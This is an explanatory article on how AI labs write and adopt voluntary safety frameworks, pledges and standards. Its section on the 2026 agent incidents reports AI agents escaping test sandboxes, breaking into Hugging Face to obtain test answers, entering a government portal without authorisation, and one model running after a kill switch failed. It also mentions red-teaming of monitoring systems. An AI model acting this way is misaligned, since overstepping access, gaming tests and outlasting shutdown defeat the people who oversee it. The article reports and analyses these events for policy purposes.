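# How AI labs draft and adopt voluntary safety standards

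## What a voluntary AI safety standard is and who is involved

A voluntary AI safety standard is a document on how companies should test AI models for dangerous abilities and guard against them. Companies adopt it without being legally required to. These standards mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that develop them, known in the field as labs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists dangers that include models that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

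The practice dates from July 2023, when seven companies made promises to President Biden on safety, security and trust. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and a week later Anthropic published its own safety policy. People now use the word "standard" for promises like these, for company policies, and for the technical documents of international standards bodies. To understand a claim that a lab "follows a standard", a reader therefore needs to know who wrote the standard and what happens if the lab stops following it.

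### Four kinds of text

A safety framework is a lab's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is an early example, and Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework". Each framework binds only the lab that wrote it. Labs also do most of the checking themselves. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee review matters under the company's framework (OpenAI, 2026). Some labs also use external reviewers, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how to select them and what access they get.

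A lab that breaks its own framework usually faces only embarrassment, unless a law attaches a penalty, as California's SB 53 does for large developers. The lab can also change the framework. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026 to version 3.4 on 8 July. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change so quickly, but anyone who wants to hold a lab to its framework must first check which version applies.

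In a joint pledge, several companies make a public promise together, usually with a government as host. A recent example is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the French presidency issued on 9 November 2026. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed it, along with ten AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings, and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The host and signatories agree on a pledge's wording, and it binds nobody else. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris Call when BetaKit reported on it.

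It was also unclear to BetaKit how anyone would enforce the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. In the United States, six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, could punish a company that breaks such a public promise.

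A technical standard is an agreed document that defines a method, measure or requirement precisely enough for several companies to apply it in the same way. A company can pledge to shut down a system that goes wrong, but a standard for shutdown would have to define what counts as going wrong, who gives the order, how quickly the model must stop, and how an outsider can test that it does. In December 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to keep its AI work under control. Experts nominated by national standards bodies write such documents. A company can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 unless a customer's contract or a law requires it. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to inspect it, and can lose the certificate if it falls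 short. A good management system does not ensure that a model is safe, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

A code of practice is an agreed text that companies may sign to show that they comply with a law. The leading example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting process, in which independent experts wrote the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Signing is optional, but the law behind the code, the EU's AI Act, applies to labs whether or not they sign, and a lab that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The AI Office checks whether labs comply. Breaking the code is not in itself illegal, but the Commission can fine a lab that has also failed in its duties under the Act.

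### How a standard is made

Formal standards bodies have the most settled procedure. The AI Standards Hub, a British centre for AI standardisation, summarises how they all work in *Standards at a glance* as one sequence of steps, from proposal to periodic review. The details here are those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies.

1. Someone proposes a standard, and the national bodies that take an active part in the relevant committee vote on the proposal over three months. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts.
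2. The committee usually sets up a working group. Its members act as independent experts and do not represent their countries.
3. The working group writes drafts until its experts agree that they have found the best technical solution. The committee's members then comment and vote, on as many further drafts as it takes to reach consensus.
4. ISO sends the draft to all its member bodies for three months. They show it to as wide a range of people at home as they can and base their national votes on the comments. Practice differs here: ISO and BSI, the British standards body, open drafts to public comment, while some other bodies ask only their members or a selected group.
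5. ISO's members approve the final text in a two-month yes-or-no vote, and ISO publishes it.
6. Each company decides whether to adopt the standard, and changes its own procedures to fit.
7. Standards bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years. The AI Standards Hub expects that AI will need quicker revision than that.

In both the fourth and fifth steps, a text passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's active members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. For example, if a committee has 30 active members and 80 countries vote in total, at least 20 of the 30 must vote yes and no more than 20 of the 80 may vote no.

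By ISO's figures, its three fixed voting periods alone add up to eight months, not counting drafting or the committee's own rounds of comment. Anthropic revised its framework four times in about half that time. The slow ISO process is probably one reason why labs and governments that want an agreed text within weeks write a pledge instead and leave the details for later. For example, the signatories of the Paris Call promised, among other things, to develop common technical standards and adhere to them.

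Consensus, the goal of the committee stage, has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an official vocabulary of standardisation, defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires a process that seeks to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity, according to a note in the entry. An objection therefore blocks consensus only if the objector maintains it, it concerns a matter of substance, and it comes from an important interested party.

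Other bodies define consensus differently. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) cites the same definition from the directives that govern ISO's work, and compares it with the rule of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules of the internet. In the task force, the dominant view of a working group generally prevails, and members can't make a view dominant just by being loud or persistent. The choice of rule would matter a good deal for frontier AI. There are only half a dozen leading labs, so almost any one of them could claim to be an "important part of the concerned interests". Under ISO's definition, a single determined lab might therefore hold up a text that all its rivals accept.

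### The organisations

The labs that appear repeatedly in this history are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia also sign pledges, though Nvidia mainly supplies the others.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as 李 (2026) recounts in the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

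Two government institutes test frontier models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI relies on labs to submit their models voluntarily. Most major labs have done so for the past two years, but in September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month.

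External evaluators are people or groups outside a lab who test its models or examine its safety work. Labs and journalists most often cite METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. Auditors, by contrast, check whether a company did what its stated policy or a standard requires. Auditors of frontier labs are still fairly new. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire theirs by 31 December 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

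Policy research groups study the rules and propose better ones. GovAI, a non-profit with an American parent and a British subsidiary, is one of the most active.

Another organisation is still being planned. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to unnamed sources, its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

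### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, repeatedly escaped the closed environments in which labs were testing them. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model when they reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis the same day at OpenAI's request, Fortune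 reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic and Meta confirmed in September that they had also failed to contain models, and Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics without authorisation in June. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually.

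These incidents prompted most of the year's drafting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face break-in in a September essay that called for common safety standards among the labs, and OpenAI's statement about a standards body came within days. The break-in also exposed gaps in existing rules. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

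The White House accord leaves the companies to set up their own controls and choose their own auditors. In California, by contrast, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended on 18 November that the state set the baseline standards and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These recommendations would need legal force to bind any lab.

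### Timeline

- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House; eight more join in September.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- 28 March 2025: The Frontier Model Forum announces its members' information-sharing agreement.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
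- July 2026: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 9 November 2026: Six governments and ten companies back the Paris Call.
- 3 December 2026: The White House announces the first deadlines under the accord, from 31 December 2026 to 31 January 2027.

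## The practices that labs are asked to agree on

Most proposals for a common standard draw on commitments that some labs already make in their own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (9 December 2025 version) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and counts how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks that lack it |
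|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 of 12 | None |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 of 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 of 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 of 12 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
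| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 of 12 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm), Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. But an element counts even if it is weak. For example, METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, yet xAI's biological threshold requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This measures how often the model refuses, so a model that contains extensive information about weapons could still pass.

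METR's count also relies on earlier versions of two frameworks, version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Both labs have since revised them, and Anthropic has rewritten its conditions for stopping.

### What each practice would require

A lab that adopts capability thresholds defines a level of dangerous ability in advance, tests its models against it, and adds protections when a model reaches it. METR found that these thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical" levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for some risks that are significant but not severe.

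Labs have recently applied their thresholds while in doubt about whether a model had reached them. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In February of that year, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

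Dangerous-capability tests need a schedule and a standard for how thorough they must be. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they are materially more capable. It also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to give warning before a model reaches a critical level between assessments. Testers are supposed to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined user would, because a badly run test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best.

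Tests before release would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule for internal use needs its own trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the lab 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's approach as containment during research, tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

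Safeguards matched to thresholds include filters that block dangerous answers, identity checks, monitoring of accounts, and teams that attack the model to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Google DeepMind also requires a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

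Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the lab's safeguards, so labs restrict and monitor access to them. Several labs describe their protection using security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. This level may involve background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of its research teams, but only if the whole industry does the same.

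The frameworks differ most in their conditions for stopping. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all competitors with models this capable can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

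Outside evaluation can mean testing a model or checking the lab's reasoning about it. METR lists GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September) among the models it has evaluated in partnership with their developers. It has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Its framework requires outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge it, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. Anthropic also promises to hire a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed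 its own procedures.

Incident reporting is not one of METR's nine elements. A lab that adopted it would have to define an incident, name who receives the report and set a deadline. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This warning about a model would not necessarily cover an accident. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The framework covers incident response (OpenAI, 2026).

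Board oversight can mean that directors approve a risk report or only that they receive a copy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report and then send it to the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that, given rivals' models, its own add little to the danger.

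A lab would have to give staff a safe channel for raising concerns and not silence them by contract. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its framework anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and promises to protect them from retaliation. Its board gets quarterly updates on the reports. Any non-disparagement clause in its contracts must leave employees free to raise safety concerns in public and to disclose that the clause exists.

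### One test result under three frameworks

Biological weapons are a good test of whether the frameworks agree, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them. The table uses Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026) and OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025), whose thresholds METR reproduces. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

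| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Maintain or improve its current protections, known as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Let a well-resourced team create and deploy a new weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse, without the rare specialist it would otherwise need | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Apply such protections to more kinds of use; identify the worst threats and advise policymakers |
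| OpenAI: High | Give "novices" with a basic relevant background meaningful help to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Have safeguards before release and security controls during development |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without a human | Not stated | Have safeguards during development as well |
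| Google DeepMind: tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Judge the remaining risk acceptable before release; have adequate security |
| Google DeepMind: critical | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | As above, plus a safety case; Security Level 2+ recommended |

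Suppose a lab recruits 100 people with biology degrees to carry out a harmless stand-in for the laboratory steps needed to produce a known pathogen. Half use the new model with its safeguards switched off, and half use only web search. Twenty of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with five of those without it.

OpenAI would probably have to treat the model as High, because the participants fit its definition of novices and the pathogen is known. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, which are unlikely to have helped the control group more than today's web search, so the gap is probably at least as large by OpenAI's measure. However, a critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the wording leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

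Anthropic could reasonably answer that the trial did not show that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold. The threshold's definition covers deploying a weapon as well as making one, and the trial tested only making one. The weapon must also have serious potential for catastrophic damage, which many known pathogens lack. If Anthropic accepted that the model had crossed the threshold, it would have to maintain protections it already has.

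Besides considering the success rates, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the extra successes would cause in its "reference scenarios". This depends on how many people would try and how far the pathogen would spread, so the same success rates could put a model at the tracked level, at the critical level or below both. Google DeepMind may also conclude that its own release adds little risk because rival models with the same ability are already available with weaker safeguards.

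So the same result would create different duties at different labs. OpenAI would need safeguards before release, Anthropic might have no new duties, and Google DeepMind might have to write a safety case. None of them would have to stop developing the model if its security was adequate.

The three labs have differed less in practice than in their texts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a framework, records that by August 2025 all three had added protections as a precaution to at least one model that might have reached this level. A real trial with this result might therefore change little for any of them. The differences in wording would matter more if a lab wanted to remove a safeguard, since it would then have to show that the model was below the lab's own threshold.

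The higher thresholds differ more between labs. A model that helped only well-funded experts to design a new pathogen could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. It might not reach either of Google DeepMind's levels, whose definitions refer only to actors with low to medium resources.

### Why similar words hide different requirements

"Evaluation" can refer to several kinds of test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes three by purpose.

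- A maximal capability evaluation looks for the most that a model can do before the lab adds safeguards. Testers may retrain the model and give it extra tools.
- A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful help is still available once the safeguards are on. Testers mainly vary their prompts.
- An uplift study measures how much better people perform with the model than without it, usually by comparing two groups.

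Two labs could both report that they had "evaluated biological risk" after running different tests. In the imaginary trial, the model looked dangerous because its safeguards were off. With good filters on, the two groups might do equally well, and a lab could truthfully report no uplift. Testing without safeguards helps to decide whether the model needs them, while testing with them on shows whether they work. A standard that required only "a biological evaluation before release" would let each lab choose which test to run.

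The Forum wants a shared vocabulary so that labs can learn from one another's tests. Its taxonomy does not set pass marks. According to its list of updates, the Forum has also published briefs on thresholds (7 February 2025) and on reporting tiers for biological tests (18 March 2025).

Labs that adopted the same terms would still have different thresholds, because they are measuring different quantities. OpenAI's High threshold is based on what people can do with the model's help. Google DeepMind's levels are based on expected harm, which depends on the behaviour of attackers and defenders as well as on the model. xAI's threshold is based on how often its model answers a set of questions. Labs could agree on every detail of a laboratory trial and still disagree about what its result required them to do.

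### What experts supported in 2023 and what labs do now

Before most of these frameworks existed, researchers at GovAI tried to find out which practices already had broad support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from labs, universities, civil society and elsewhere to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied (55.4%). The respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

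The average rating was 1.39, and on a typical statement 85.2% of respondents agreed. The experts gave the highest ratings to risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities (1.9 each), followed by third-party model audits, safety restrictions on how people use models, and red-teaming (1.8 each). They gave the lowest ratings to notifying other labs (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting labs scrutinise one another (0.7). Notifying affected parties, and notifying a government before release, each scored 0.9.

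Lab employees agreed with the statements more strongly than academics did, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16. This may be partly because the researchers took some statements from what labs were already doing or planning. The researchers also chose whom to invite, so the percentages describe that group and not the whole field. It is also easy to agree that labs should test for dangerous capabilities when nobody has to decide which test to use or what happens if a model fails it. The survey is good evidence that the general idea of each practice was uncontroversial in 2023, but weak evidence that respondents would have accepted any particular requirement.

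Leading labs now use all five of the most popular practices. Google DeepMind and Anthropic assess risk and test for dangerous capabilities, all twelve frameworks METR counted include safeguards on released models, and red-teaming is routine. Third-party testing is the least assured of the five because labs can often decline it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Labs have also adopted some of the unpopular practices, at least in part. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is a form of notifying other labs, and a lab that submits a model to AISI before release in effect notifies a government. METR's nine elements do not include scrutiny by rival labs or avoiding capability jumps.

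### Which practices an outsider could check today

The ranking below is a judgement of how precisely someone could write each requirement today and how reliably an outsider could tell whether a lab had met it. The practices near the top mostly concern procedure, so a lab could comply with all of them and still release a dangerous model.

1. **Outside evaluation.** A standard can fix who qualifies as a reviewer, what they see and when they publish. Anthropic's rules already do most of this. A published review is proof that one took place, though readers must trust the reviewer on whether the access was good enough.
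2. **Protection for staff.** A lawyer can read the contracts and check that a reporting channel exists. Retaliation is harder to prove.
3. **Board oversight.** Minutes show what the directors received and approved, though not how hard they thought about it.
4. **Incident reporting.** The deadline and the recipient are easy to specify, but the definition of an incident is not: even the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold. Outsiders also can't count incidents that a lab fails to notice.
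5. **Protection of weights.** RAND's levels provide a common scale, and hired attackers can test a lab's defences. But Google DeepMind follows the goals of those levels and not RAND's list of concrete measures, so two labs at "level 3" may have different protections. Labs also have good reason to keep the details secret.
6. **Dangerous-capability tests.** A standard can set the timing and the method, and an outsider with access can repeat many tests. A low score remains ambiguous, since it can mean a weak model or a half-hearted test.
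7. **Safeguards matched to thresholds.** An outsider who gets past a safeguard has proved that it can fail. One who does not get past it has proved much less, because attackers keep adapting. METR's template suggests that thousands of hours of red-teaming should find no universal way round the safeguards, which is about as close to a pass mark as anyone has come.
8. **Capability thresholds.** Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe" do most of the work in the biological thresholds, and each lab interprets its own. Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but xAI's shows how a number can measure the wrong thing.
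9. **Conditions for stopping.** These inherit all the vagueness of the thresholds. Under Anthropic's version an auditor would also have to judge how far ahead of its rivals the lab was and how good their precautions were, and Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

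## One lab publishes a policy and others follow

The shared elements that METR counted come from a type of policy that an outside group designed in 2023, not from a meeting. One lab adopted this type of policy straight away. Other labs then wrote their own versions, a few early and most only when a government deadline was close.

### The proposal and its first adopter

The outside group was ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR at the end of that year. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, asked each lab to specify what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or building more capable models without better ones. It said a good policy would have five parts: the limits on dangerous capability, the protections, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model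 passes a limit (including a pause), and a way for outsiders to check that the lab does all this.

One of METR's examples is a model that could help a would-be terrorist make a biological weapon. The lab would have to stop every user, including its own staff, from getting that help, and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. If it could not prevent misuse, it would not release the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with that ability until it could prevent theft.

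METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would halt if tests found dangerous abilities and continue if they found none. This only works if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as practice for later regulation.

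Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier, on 19 September. METR had already been consulting "several parties" by then, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who influenced whom. The first version set out AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the protections they required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. A year later Anthropic wrote that it had aimed to offer an example that might inspire others.

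Governments took an interest early. METR noted that a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, had already talked about responsible scaling. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about his company's policy at the summit (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). Other labs then published similar documents under various names (AISafety.info, *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*).

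| Lab | First framework | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | METR was consulting on its proposal; Britain was preparing its summit |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (trial version) | The British summit had ended six weeks earlier |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised frameworks in Seoul four days later |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | The Seoul promise fell due at a Paris summit on 10–11 February |
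| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (finished) | The same deadline; then xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code in July |

OpenAI's trial version was closest to METR's design. It scored models from low to critical in four risk areas. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or below.

### If-then commitments

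Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR word its proposal and later joined Anthropic, made the fullest case for policies of this kind in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He called them if-then commitments. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post on Anthropic's policy, quote a passage that gives the formula: if a model has capability X, the lab must have protections Y in place, and it will delay the model if it needs time to prepare them.

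This approach is attractive because nobody has to settle today how dangerous AI will become. A lab pays for expensive protections only when a model needs them, but it knows in advance what to prepare. Karnofsky's post also describes the hope that lawmakers would treat the labs' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation if political will turned out strong, and notes that those practices might be the best available if it turned out weak. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats any protection that labs widely practise as a possible influence on policy, so on this view a commitment can be useful without being ironclad.

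The obvious objection to these policies is that companies set their own standards. The lab chooses which capabilities to test for, designs the tests, decides whether a model has passed, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Siméon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argues that established risk management first sets an acceptable level of risk and then designs tests to match. A lab that starts with capabilities never has to state what probability of catastrophe it would accept. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists Campos's critique alongside a defence titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

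METR would reply that outsiders can compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators would probably ask for more than labs had asked of themselves. But outsiders cannot stop a lab from rewriting its policy. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, saying that it added "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic alone decided that it was good enough.

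### Clauses that depend on rivals

A pause by one lab does little good if its rivals carry on. In 2023 METR therefore suggested an exception. A lab might in some scenarios continue its work if it believed that other labs' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was "no longer safe".

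Labs wrote their own versions of this escape clause, and these became easier to use. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another lab reached a capability threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

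OpenAI followed in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's framework can have a similar effect. A model meets its thresholds only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally capable model can keep Meta's below the threshold.

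Suppose labs A and B both have strict filters on biological questions, and lab C releases an equally capable model with none. A and B can each argue, correctly, that relaxing their own filters adds little risk, because anyone they refuse can go to C. If both relax, a determined attacker is no better off than before, but a careless or impulsive one now has three places to get help. Lab D can then cite A and B, both respected companies, as precedents along with C. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this decline, but it still sets OpenAI's safeguards relative to those of the least careful lab.

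Some conditional clauses are harmless. For example, METR's template framework relaxes its security rules for models weaker than one that anyone can already download, and a thief would gain nothing by stealing such a model.

It is harder to show that one lab's clause caused another's. OpenAI may have imitated others, since its clause came six months after Anthropic's second version and a year and a half after METR's suggestion. But every lab faces the same competitive problem, and each could have reached the same solution independently.

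### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, withdrew the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following on its own.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can go far beyond its own plans. For a model that could help an expert-backed team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, it recommended that labs have safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, probably with model weights secured at around RAND's level 4. Its own plan was only to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers. All that remains of its pause pledge is the two narrow promises to delay described in the previous section, both of which depend on where rivals stand.

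Under a new clause in its policy, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a rival's protection if the rival adopts one that is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend). Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026,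 nearly three months early. The Roadmap has therefore led to real work, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

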